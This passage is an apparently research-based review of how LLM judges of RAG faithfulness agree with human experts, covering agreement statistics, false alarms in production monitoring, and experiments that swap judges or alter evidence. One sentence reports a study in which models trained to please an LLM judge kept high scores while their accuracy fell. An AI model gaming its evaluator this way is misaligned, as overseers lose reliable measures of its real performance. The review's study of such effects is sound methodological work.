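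The measured agreement between a judge and experts can depend heavily on how agreement is defined. Li and colleagues' review reports that a judge of medical summaries agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is very easy when the experts disagree. If three experts choose between two labels and split, either label matches at least one of them. If the three were unanimous on about a third of the items, a coin toss would match at least one expert 83% of the time and the majority 50% of the time.

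The actual judge may have done better than a coin flip, because 51% is well above chance on a scale with many grades. But the 83% alone is weak evidence that the judge is good, because it could also be high if the experts rarely agree.

### Legal relevance and court decisions

The legal evidence is thinner. Pradhan and colleagues at Bloomberg used 117 queries from users of the company's legal research service. Their GPT-4o judge had a kappa of 0.35 and an AC2 of 0.78 on the same ratings. These figures measure agreement on how relevant retrieved passages are to a query, on a scale from 1 to 4. A passage can be highly relevant without supporting anything in the answer. The paper refers to human expert rankings but doesn't describe the experts or report how well they agreed with one another.

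Pradhan and colleagues wanted to know which statistic to use for choosing a judge, and their table of six judges shows why this matters:

| Judge | Kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, quadratic weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
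| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o comes first on every measure. Llama 2 comes last on kappa and second on rank correlation, so it ordered passages sensibly but rarely gave the same grade as the human raters.

They recommend AC2 when most ratings fall into one category, but that matters little in their own example. Alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does, but it can also account for how far apart two grades are, and it gives GPT-4o 0.70. Most of the difference between 0.35 and 0.78 therefore probably comes from giving credit for near misses.

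The paper's appendix also explains AC2 incorrectly. It says that AC2 is stable because it divides by the variability of the labels, $1-\sum p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$. But this quantity shrinks towards zero when one label dominates, and dividing by it makes alpha and kappa fall. AC2 instead uses it to calculate chance agreement, which therefore stays low in that case.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, compared three language models with a lawyer on whether passages from a court case supported a legal finding, rather than a generated answer. A classifier predicted from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and two techniques picked out the passages that had led to the prediction. A legal expert picked passages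 from the same ten cases by hand. A second expert read all 30 sets of passages and decided whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach that finding. The three models also judged the passages, and their verdicts were compared with the second expert's.

Judging whether facts support a legal conclusion is harder than judging whether a passage states a claim, because it depends on the law as well as the text. Four legal experts needed twelve pilot decisions and several rounds of discussion to agree on guidelines, including what "supports" should mean. One person made the final verdicts, so the study has no measure of agreement between experts to compare the models with.

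Namazov and colleagues also use "faithfulness" differently, to mean how well the passages account for the classifier's prediction. Passages could score well on this measure and still differ substantially from the reasons the legal experts considered important.

Neither legal study compares an LLM judge's decisions with lawyers' decisions on whether a retrieved source supports a claim in a generated answer. The medical results are a poor substitute because a legal claim may depend on an exception in another section of the law, or on whether a later court has overruled the case it cites.

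### What moderate agreement means when experts disagree

Pakull and colleagues cite a medical benchmark, MedHELM, in which a panel of language models scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians. This counts as "moderate", but it was higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. The same score would be poor on a task where clinicians agreed almost perfectly.

A simple model shows how much the experts' agreement changes the interpretation. Assume that half the claims are unsupported, that every claim has a correct label, and that raters make their mistakes independently and equally often on both kinds of claim. If one rater is right with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, their kappa is

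$$\kappa = (2a-1)(2b-1)$$

Two experts who are equally accurate therefore reveal their accuracy through their agreement with each other. With that known, the judge's accuracy follows from its kappa with one of them. Here is what a judge–expert kappa of 0.50 implies:

| Kappa between two experts | Accuracy of each expert | Highest kappa a perfect judge could reach with one expert | Accuracy of a judge with a kappa of 0.50 |
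|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 80% | 0.59 | 92% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 0.77 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 0.95 | 76% |

The judge is more accurate than the experts in the first row, but in the third it is wrong about ten times as often as they are. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the judge's kappa.

The UK faithfulness ratings fit the model's assumptions fairly well, since about half to two-thirds of the larger models' answers passed. With three kappas and three unknown accuracies, the equations have one solution, in which the judge is right 94% of the time and the experts 87% and 91%. The confidence intervals are far too wide to establish that the three rank in this order, and any mistake the judge shares with an expert raises its estimated accuracy. But the calculation shows that a very good judge can have a kappa of 0.64 with a single expert.

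The experts agreed with each other on factual consistency with a kappa of 0.46, so a perfect judge could reach about 0.68 with either of them. The judge's kappas of 0.06 and 0.17 are too low to be explained by disagreement between the experts.

The model does not hold when experts disagree because they follow different rules. On the advice about kidney disease and the 40 mg dose, for example, a strict expert and a lenient one would disagree without either making a mistake, so there is no single correct answer against which to estimate accuracy. A judge's agreement with each expert then mainly shows whose rule it follows. This may have happened with the clarity ratings in the UK study, where the judge had a kappa of 0.61 with one expert and 0.26 with the other. Averaging the two would give a "moderate" 0.44, which does not describe the judge's agreement with either expert.

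Reporting the judge's results separately for items on which the experts agreed would help with both problems. If there are two possible labels and two independent experts, each right 90% of the time, choose the same one, that label is right 98.8% of the time, so a judge that contradicts it is probably wrong. When the experts disagree, a judge's disagreement with either of them may only show that the question needs a clearer rule.

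Pakull and colleagues separated their items by how far the experts agreed. They report that judges and experts disagreed most where the experts were unanimous, but this result comes from a measure that compares the whole spread of ratings, which is strictest when all the experts give the same rating. The judges' average error on the five-point ratings was slightly smaller on the items where the experts agreed more. For the pairs of discharge summaries, the judges were much more accurate when most of the experts preferred the same summary than when they were split, but their accuracy improved little more when the experts were unanimous.

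## Agreement checks on single systems and in daily use

Few teams can pay several physicians to label the same answers. In a typical paper about a single application, two or three people label a small sample, and the comparison of their labels with the judge's takes up a page or less.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of RAGAS for the programming language R and tries it on an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) gives models a summary of map data about a neighbourhood and checks what they write about the neighbourhood. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), a study at the telecoms company Orange,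 compares metrics from four libraries with ratings of answers about the company's business. The table also includes the Romanian test by Creanga and Dinu.

| Study | Task | Raters | Items | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farinas and colleagues | Grade support from 0 to 2 | 3 | 39 answers | Weighted kappa | 0.40 |
| Rehman and colleagues | Mark statements as supported or not | 2 | 383 statements | Raw agreement | 90% to 93% |
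| | | | | AC1 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| | | | | Kappa | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Creanga and Dinu | Pick the more faithful of two answers | 2 | 100 pairs | Raw agreement | 96% |
| Perez | Label each claim's source and correctness | 1 | 2,203 claims | Kappa | 0.69 |
| Brabant | Rate factuality and relevance from 1 to 5 | 2 | 96 answers | Pearson correlation | weak for faithfulness metrics |

These results don't show which judge is better, because the judges in the Romanian study only had to distinguish between an answer based on a document and one written without it, and nearly all the statements in the R study were supported.

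### High agreement with few errors found

Rehman and colleagues call the agreement on faithfulness "very strong", based on raw agreement and AC1. They attribute the low kappas to the rarity of unsupported statements. The published coefficients are precise enough to reconstruct how many statements each rater flagged as unsupported:

| | Anatomy | Policy brief | *Alice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 131 | 175 | 77 |
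| Flagged by both annotators | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Flagged by only one annotator | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Flagged by the judge and both annotators | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge's average agreement with an annotator | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| The same, if the judge had flagged nothing | 93.9% | 93.7% | 91.6% |

The judge caught only 4 of the 17 statements that both annotators considered unsupported. It flagged 17 statements in total, 11 of which neither annotator considered unsupported. On all three texts, a program that accepted every statement would have agreed with the annotators slightly more often than the judge did.

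Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the annotators seldom flagged the same statements. They still conclude that the results support using the tool for assessment and that gpt-4o-mini, the model they used as the judge, is good enough. That conclusion seems wrong for a tool meant to find unsupported statements. The average faithfulness scores don't show the disagreement, because the judge's average was within 0.09 of the annotators' on every text.

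The geographic study shows how much rare errors contribute to the low kappa. Perez used Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge and gave every claim one of four labels: correct according to the summary, a misreading of the summary, correct outside knowledge, or false outside information. When these are merged into "acceptable" and "error", raw agreement is 91.6%, almost the same as in the R study, but kappa is higher, at 0.74.

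Errors were more common here, at about a fifth of the claims judging from the agreement figures, partly because some of the models were very small and one question in each conversation contained a false premise. If the geographic judge had worked equally well on a set with as low a share of unsupported statements as the R study's, its kappa would have been a little under 0.6, so rarity explains only part of the gap. The judge also found roughly four in five of the errors that the human annotator marked, perhaps because it was a much stronger model or because the errors were easier to see.

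The kappa of 0.74 doesn't measure faithfulness, because correct outside knowledge counts as acceptable. The judge and the annotator often disagreed about whether a claim came from the supplied text. In 88 of their 330 disagreements, the annotator thought a claim followed from the summary, while the judge called it outside knowledge. One such claim was that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce. Either label is defensible, depending on how much inference the rules allow.

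The university chatbot's judge, GPT-5.4, gave 28 of 39 answers the same grade as the median human rater, with a weighted kappa of 0.400. On answers from a second version of the chatbot, it matched the median rater on 29 of 39, but kappa was 0.389. Farinas and colleagues call the first result "moderate" and the second "fair", although the difference is negligible in a sample this small.

The human raters gave the same grade to about 90% of the first version's answers, with an alpha of 0.894, so unclear rules can't explain most of the judge's disagreements with them. On the second version, the raters' alpha was only 0.661, so the similar kappa there is weaker evidence against the judge. The judge's average grade for the first version was 1.667 and the humans' was 1.632, so a developer who compared only the averages would have concluded that the judge and the raters agreed almost perfectly.

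### Why small checks can flatter a judge

Questions that the documents can't answer are an important test, because the model may invent an answer instead of declining. Rehman and colleagues left them out because RAGAS has no good way to score a refusal. Farinas and colleagues had 43 test questions, but a filter blocked four attempts at misuse before the search step, so those four couldn't be graded for groundedness. Both decisions are sensible for a study of the metric, but they make the sample less like daily use.

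The annotators in the R study also labelled the statements that the judge had extracted, so the agreement figures do not reflect any mistakes the judge made when splitting the answers into statements.

The same model wrote and judged the answers in the R study, and Gemini models did both in the Romanian one. A model that produced a false detail when writing an answer may well accept the same detail when judging it. Creanga and Dinu list this as a possible reason for the high agreement they found.

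Their 96% is also the best of nine results, from three judges with three methods each. The other eight ranged from 76% to 87%. Choosing the best result on the same data makes it look better than it would on new data. If nine judges were each right 85% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, the best of them would still score about 90% on average in a test of 100 pairs. The lead over the other eight is too large to be only luck, but the 96% would probably fall on new pairs. A developer who rewrites a judge's prompt until it matches a labelled sample has the same problem, and needs a second labelled sample to find out how good the judge is.

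Farinas and colleagues put three graded examples in the judge's prompt to bring it closer to the human rubric. The judge still disagreed with the raters on more than a quarter of the answers, so a few examples don't guarantee good agreement.

The effect of expertise is harder to estimate, because none of these studies had both specialists and lay people label the same items. Rehman and colleagues told their two annotators to ignore their own knowledge of the subject and to rely on the most literal evidence when in doubt. This probably helped them agree on more than 95% of the statements. But an anatomist might have noticed errors that a literal comparison misses, so the result doesn't show how well the judge would agree with an anatomist.

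### Correlation on a single system

Orange's evaluators were employees who knew language technology, and one of them had helped write the test questions. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.85. The four metrics called "faithfulness" or "hallucination" correlated only weakly with the evaluators' average rating.

The evaluators rated whether answers were factual and relevant, using reference answers that these metrics didn't receive, so this result isn't evidence that the metrics measure faithfulness badly.

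Brabant points out that high correlations can be just as misleading when a test covers only one system. A metric that measured only how easy each question is would still correlate with the human ratings, because easy questions tend to get better answers. But it would be useless for comparing two systems, because it would give both the same score on every question.

Something like this may have happened with one of the metrics from RAGChecker, another of the libraries. It is meant to measure whether the search found the right information, but its correlation with the ratings of the final answers was close to 0.7. A more direct measure, the share of the reference passages' words that the search returned, had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant suspects the metric partly reflects the question's difficulty. He recommends testing at least two systems and comparing their answers to the same question,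 which removes the effect of difficulty.

### Ratings that don't allow agreement to be computed

In *AquiLLM*, Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) had five astronomers put ten questions, up to three times each, to a RAG system built on 31 documents from the astronomers' field. The astronomers rated the faithfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the 141 rated answers averaged 3.80.

Each astronomer rated only the answers from their own sessions, and the system wrote a new answer every time, so no two astronomers rated the same text. If one gave a 5 and another a 2 on the same question, the second may have received a worse answer or may be stricter, and the data can't show which. Boscoe and colleagues recognise this and don't report a measure of agreement between raters.

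Ratings varied most on two questions that required comparing models or datasets, where fewer than half of the ratings were within one point of the question's average. The system may have been erratic on hard questions, or the astronomers may have disagreed about what a faithful comparison looks like.

The study didn't use an LLM judge, but someone could run one on the 141 answers and compare its scores with the ratings. But without knowing how closely the astronomers agreed with one another, they couldn't tell whether a kappa of 0.5 was good or bad. Having two astronomers rate the same few dozen answers would have measured this with little extra work.

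### False alarms in monitoring

Once a system is in use, a judge may check every answer and send the ones it flags to a person. Errors are often much rarer there than in a test set, which changes how many of the flags are right. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are unfaithful, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

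Take a judge that catches 90% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. For 10,000 answers, this gives:

| Unfaithful answers | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Raw agreement with the truth | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% | 0.25 |

The judge is equally good in every row. On a balanced benchmark, its flags are almost always right. In a product where 1% of answers are unfaithful, about 85% of its flags are false alarms, even though raw agreement is slightly higher than on the benchmark. For half of its flags in that product to be right, the judge could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of faithful answers.

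False alarms also make it hard to see whether a product is getting worse. If the share of unfaithful answers doubled from 1% to 2%, the share of flagged answers would rise only from 5.9% to 6.7%. If the judge's false-alarm rate instead rose from 5% to 6%, the share of flagged answers would rise slightly more, even if the answers had not changed.

### MagicSchool's monitoring

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, had this problem on a large scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure. Most check an answer's safety, tone, teaching value or structure, so the results don't test faithfulness monitoring, but the same arithmetic applies.

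In six months, 2.5 million checks produced 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. Some of the unconfirmed failures may have been real, since the second model can also be wrong. Separately, an upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in one day, and the company's staff had to spend time working out that the product itself had not got worse.

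Rohlfs and colleagues chose a model separately for each judge, rewrote many of the grading instructions to be more lenient, and had most judges check an answer several times and flag it only if every run failed it. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 artificial test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

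To check that the judges still caught serious failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 artificial examples of obvious ones, and the final versions caught them all. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had used the same examples to choose the final versions, and the judges for the most critical failures had to catch every one to be selected. The smallest set had only 12 examples, so even without this selection, the true catch rate for that kind of failure could be as low as 73.5%. The 49% may also be optimistic, because they chose which versions to keep partly by the number of flags on the same test cases.

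Requiring several runs to agree could reduce a faithfulness monitor's false alarms, but how much depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. In the example with 1% unfaithful answers, three runs with unrelated mistakes would reduce the 495 false alarms to about one, while still catching 73 of the 100 unfaithful answers. But if half of the false alarms come from passages the judge misreads every time, about 248 would remain. Even if the three runs still caught 90 unfaithful answers, only 27% of the flags would be right.

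Some of the more lenient instructions would be risky for checking faithfulness. Under one, the judge passes an answer unless the failure dominates it. That makes sense when the failure is a tiresome writing style, but the rule would also pass an answer about a medicine in which only the dose is wrong.

One of MagicSchool's 21 judges checks for ungrounded claims, but many of the judges are given only the model's output, to keep their prompts short. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used LLM-AggreFact to compare judges with and without the source text. The best judge without it had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, while the worst judge with it had 77.5%. A company that wants to monitor faithfulness therefore has to store the retrieved passages with each answer.

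### Auditing a judge in use

Netflix has people monitor its LLM judge after it goes into service. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a post on Netflix's technology blog, the judge checks model-written explanations of why a film or series is recommended. It blocks bad explanations and gives reasons the model can use to rewrite them. The system handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during the trial. People regrade about 300 a week, send the judge back for tuning if it drifts, and approve any change to its grading rules. Netflix hasn't published figures on how well this works, and the judge doesn't compare the explanations with retrieved documents.

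A weekly sample of 300 answers would immediately reveal a collapse like the one at MagicSchool, but it would be much worse at showing that a judge had started to miss rare errors. If 1% of answers are unfaithful, a random sample of 300 contains about three unfaithful answers, too few to tell whether the judge catches 90% or 60% of them.

Checking a separate sample of the flagged answers takes little work and gives an estimate of how many flags are right. In the example with 1% unfaithful answers, 100 flags would include about 15 correct ones. Missed errors are harder to find, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged answers are unfaithful, so someone could read 1,000 of them and find just one. A developer can instead plant errors, for example by changing a number in an answer known to be faithful, and count how many the judge catches. Like MagicSchool's set of obvious failures, this test has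 a weakness if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

Lagonsin (2026) reported in October, in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, that Google's guidance on auditing judges has three parts. The first is to run the judge several times on the same output and see how much its scores vary. Large variations suggest that the grading instructions are ambiguous. Small variations are only mildly reassuring, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

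The second part is to compare the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa. This would have exposed the problem in the R study. But setting a fixed minimum kappa would be a mistake, because the judge in the monitoring example would pass or fail depending on how common errors were.

The third part is to use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two models on the same output. According to Lagonsin, Google suggests that comparing the models can reveal a decline in judging quality without immediate human review. The comparison should work when only one model changes, as in MagicSchool's upgrade. It can't reveal mistakes that the models share, so people still have to check some answers on which the judges agree.

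## Experiments that change the judge or the evidence

When an LLM judge and a person disagree, the cause may be the judge model, its instructions, the evidence or the person. Several studies have varied one of these to see how much the verdicts change, and most kept the answers fixed.

### A different judge for the same answers

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* scored its answers with RAGAS, using GPT-5.1 as the judge, then rescored 220 of them with Claude Opus 4.7. Two experts with experience in evaluating RAG systems scored 50 other answers. The questions covered general knowledge.

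| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and RAGAS | Opus and RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50 | 50 | 220 |
| Kappa (scores split at 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% | 54% |

A developer who saw only the 0.92 would think RAGAS was nearly as good as an expert, but the 0.35 alone would make them doubt that it measured anything stable. The 0.92 is less reliable than it looks because it corresponds to a single disagreement among the 50 answers, only seven or eight of which scored below 0.5.

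The 0.35 reflects a change in scoring method as well as a change of model. RAGAS splits an answer into claims and averages the verdicts, while Opus gave each whole answer one of five scores from 0 to 1. Rounding to the nearest of those five scores moves a score by at most 0.125, so it can't explain the gaps of more than 0.2 that affected almost half the answers. But judging an answer whole may well produce different verdicts from judging it claim by claim. Running RAGAS with Opus would have isolated the effect of the model.

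In another comparison from the same paper, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same 80 answers. Kendall's tau between their scores was only 0.38, but the two experts' taus with GPT-5.1 were also low, at 0.46 and 0.40. On this measure, Claude agreed with GPT-5.1 about as well as an expert did.

The researchers conclude that changing the judge shifts the scores but preserves the ranking of RAG systems. The evidence is thin because the 80 answers came from only two configurations. When two LLMs instead compared pairs of answers from 12 configurations, they called 79% of the comparisons ties, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs with similar RAGAS scores, so the result suggests that small differences in faithfulness scores are not worth acting on, but it doesn't show that RAGAS ranks systems badly in general.

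A newer judge can also look worse than an older one because it finds more errors. *EJAI* (2026), which presents an AI tool for public debate about data centres and environmental justice, compared GPT-4o with GPT-6 Astra on 185 claims. Two researchers labelled each claim independently, which gave 370 labels, 35 of them "unsupported". The last two columns of this table follow from the published counts:

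| Judge | Claims flagged | Raw agreement with raters | Raters' flags matched | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 90.0% | 6 of 35 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 85.1% | 15 of 35 | 0.27 |
| A judge that flags nothing | 0 | 90.5% | 0 of 35 | 0 |

The researchers treat a judge as reliable if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, which was 88.6% of the time in this study. GPT-4o passes this test. GPT-6 Astra fails it, even though it found more than twice as many of the errors marked by raters. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people more often than either model.

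The two raters disagreed too often to be a firm standard. Only 7 claims got a flag from both raters, while 21 got a flag from just one, for a kappa of about 0.34. Some of GPT-6 Astra's extra flags may therefore mark errors that the raters missed. *EJAI* sensibly reports the faithfulness scores from both judges.

### A pilot with partly covered questions

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) studied three-part questions that the supplied text answers only in part. One question asked whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the student needs, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The supplied text might cover only two of these. Five questions, each with six versions of the text, gave 30 cases, and two models answered every case five times.

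The judge gave a separate verdict for each part. If the text covered a part, one possible verdict was that the model had answered from the text but added an unsupported claim. This included overstating the text, as when "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5".

Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge all the answers, then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge them again. The table shows the share of covered parts in which each judge found an added claim. In half of the runs, the answering model was also told to use only the supplied text.

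| Answers written by | Told to use only the text | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Changing the judge also affected which model looked better. Without the extra instruction, Haiku judged that its own answers handled 54% of all parts correctly and Llama's 44%, a lead with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 19 points. With Sonnet as judge, Haiku no longer led, scoring 30% to Llama's 32%.

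Sonnet was stricter, but the study can't show that it was right. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 (kappa 0.52) and with Sonnet on 22 (kappa 0.61). A difference of two parts could easily be luck. The parts also came from the runs with the extra instruction, so they are weak evidence about the jump from 0.25 to 0.56 in the runs without it.

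Mohammadi also ran RAGAS on 20 answers that he had labelled by hand, counting a score below 1 as a finding that the answer contained at least one unsupported claim. RAGAS agreed with him on 15 of the 20 answers, and his own judge agreed on 19. RAGAS scored every answer below 1, including the five he considered clean, so its kappa was 0. His judge's kappa was about 0.87.

No other cut-off would have separated the clean answers from the rest. RAGAS had marked down advice, arithmetic on figures from the text, and statements such as "I don't have that information". Mohammadi concludes that RAGAS is unsuitable when a good answer has to say what is missing from the text. His result supports this, though it comes from only 20 answers. The comparison also favours his own judge, because the same person wrote its instructions and labelled the answers.

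### Leniency and self-preference

Haiku may have missed added claims because it is a generally lenient judge, or because it favours its own answers. General leniency probably explains most of the gap, since Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers. But the increase was larger for Haiku's answers (0.31) than for Llama's (0.15), and self-preference could explain that difference.

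There is less reason to suspect self-preference in the runs with the extra instruction, where the increase was 0.15 for Haiku's answers and 0.11 for Llama's. The two models also write differently, and Haiku's added claims may have been harder to notice. Sonnet comes from the same company as Haiku and might share some of its preferences, in which case the comparison would understate those preferences. A better test would add a judge from Llama's family and one from a third company. If each judge were unusually lenient only towards its own family's answers, self-preference would be the likely cause.

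A judge can also overrate related models without preferring their style. Li and colleagues point out that models from one family share training data and gaps in knowledge, so a GPT judge may accept an error in a GPT model's answer. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer wouldn't help.

Leniency is common among judges from different companies. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four models judge whether medical answers expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty, and compared their verdicts with those of the stricter of two clinicians on 50 answers:

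| Judge | Passed an answer the clinician failed | Failed an answer the clinician passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini | 12 | 3 |
| Grok | 10 | 4 |

The judges look more lenient when compared with only the stricter clinician than they would if compared with both. Even so, ratios from 2.5:1 to 16:1 are hard to attribute to self-preference, because all four judges erred in the same direction. The task also differed from checking support, although GPT-4o was lenient on support too, both at TREC and in *EJAI*. GPT-6 Astra is an exception, since it flagged more claims than the average rater.

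*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that when an answering model is trained to score well with an LLM judge, its scores can stay high while its accuracy falls.

### Changing the instructions

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt tuned to match human labels also works on new items and with other judges. They had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages. The judges rated how well each text matched its facts from 1 to 5, deducting points for omissions and unsupported claims.

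The researchers rated 540 texts themselves and revised the prompt repeatedly, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. They then gave the finished prompt to three other models and tested all of them on 108 new texts. The table shows quadratically weighted kappa with the human ratings:

| Judge | 540 texts used for tuning | 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
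| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the model used to tune the prompt, did much worse on the new texts. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, with the prompt tailored to the mistakes DeepSeek made on the first 540 texts. That is plausible, because the prompt was not tuned on the other models' mistakes. Some change is expected with only 108 new texts, but DeepSeek's drop was four times as large as the 0.05 rise for GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort.

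DeepSeek had the lowest kappa on both sets, which may be partly because the researchers used its first ratings to select a balance of high-scoring and low-scoring texts. Low ratings were probably rare among all the texts, so this would have brought in unusually many texts that DeepSeek had underrated.

The wording of the labels can matter as much as the tuning. In Mohammadi's pilot, the first version of the instructions had no verdict for an added claim, and he and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts, for a kappa of 0.89. After he added that verdict, they agreed on 18 of 30 parts from other answers, and kappa was 0.45. When he re-read the twelve disagreements, he attributed five to his own errors and three to the judge's, and considered four borderline. The new verdict made the judge's task harder, because it now had to tell an answer from a slightly exaggerated one, which Mohammadi also found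 hard. A kappa measured before a change in the instructions therefore doesn't show that the judge is reliable afterwards.

### Absurd, altered and false evidence

Altering the evidence can show whether a judge uses it or relies on what it learned in training, whereas removing the evidence altogether, as in the DeepEval test without retrieved text, mostly shows how the scoring rule works.

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) contains 144 tests for LLM judges, covering nine questions with 16 situations each, created by slightly varying the passages and answers. In some tests, the answer cites the wrong passage, leaves out relevant information or claims that there is no answer when there is one. In others, the passages contain absurd statements and the answer repeats them accurately. A judge should give these answers full marks for faithfulness, and one that marks them down is using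 its own knowledge.

Muller and colleagues ran RAGAS and DeepEval on the tests with GPT-4 as the judge. Three people estimated the share of faithful facts in each answer, and a tool passed a test if its score was within 0.2 of their average. Both tools failed many of the tests, although earlier work had found that RAGAS scores correlate with human judgements.

The human estimates for the same answer never differed by more than 0.125, so vague standards can't explain the failures. The 0.2 margin was also generous. If one of an answer's six facts is wrong, the correct score is 0.83, but a tool that misses the error and gives 1 still passes.

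The two tools also produced very different results. Muller and colleagues attribute this to the tools' prompts, since they regard the two definitions of faithfulness as similar. DeepEval's current default ignores unsupported claims unless they contradict the retrieved text. If the version they tested did the same, this scoring rule would explain part of the difference. These results are from 2024, and newer judges may do much better.

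Kochelka and colleagues used both true and false facts. They made the false ones by swapping names, places and dates at random. One altered text dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620, but Llama 4 Scout still wrote 1620. That answer is true but unfaithful to the text, and an LLM judge could easily accept it if its training data included the real date.

On average, Kimi K3 rated texts based on false facts only 0.049 points lower than texts based on the matching true facts. When DeepSeek judged the same texts, the gap was 0.177 points. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the researchers could have concluded that models are noticeably less faithful to facts they don't believe.

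Even the smaller difference may come from the judge. On the texts that the researchers rated themselves, Kimi's ratings were higher than theirs by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. This gap of 0.19 points is about four times the effect that Kimi measured. Neither Kimi nor DeepSeek could reliably identify which texts rested on false facts, so the judge doesn't seem to penalise false statements simply because it recognises them as false.

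Telling the judge whether the facts were true, false or invented did not improve its agreement with the researchers. DeepSeek's ratings rose by 0.148 points, and its weighted kappa fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi's kappa hardly changed, from 0.717 to 0.709.

### The medical judge and the altered concepts

The medical judge whose kappa dropped from 0.78 to 0.24 comes from *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026). A language model played patients with depression, each with a profile of diagnoses, medicines and procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the simulated patients described these correctly, misrepresented them or mentioned things not in the profile. A registered nurse and a psychology graduate labelled the same conversations.

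The model rarely made mistakes, so a judge could have scored well by accepting everything. To prevent this, the researchers replaced some medical concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes mellitus". The results contain 1,786 concepts, 292 of them altered.

| | Kappa, all concepts | Kappa, altered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and psychology graduate | 0.73 | 0.30 |
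| Judge and human labels | 0.78 | 0.24 |

The two people's agreement with each other fell almost as far as the judge's agreement with them, so the drop does not by itself show a serious failure of the judge. Much of the drop arises because nearly all the altered concepts should get the same label, "inaccurate", which makes chance agreement high. The published F1 scores imply that the judge and the people still gave the same label to roughly three-quarters of the altered concepts, and that the two people matched each other about as often.

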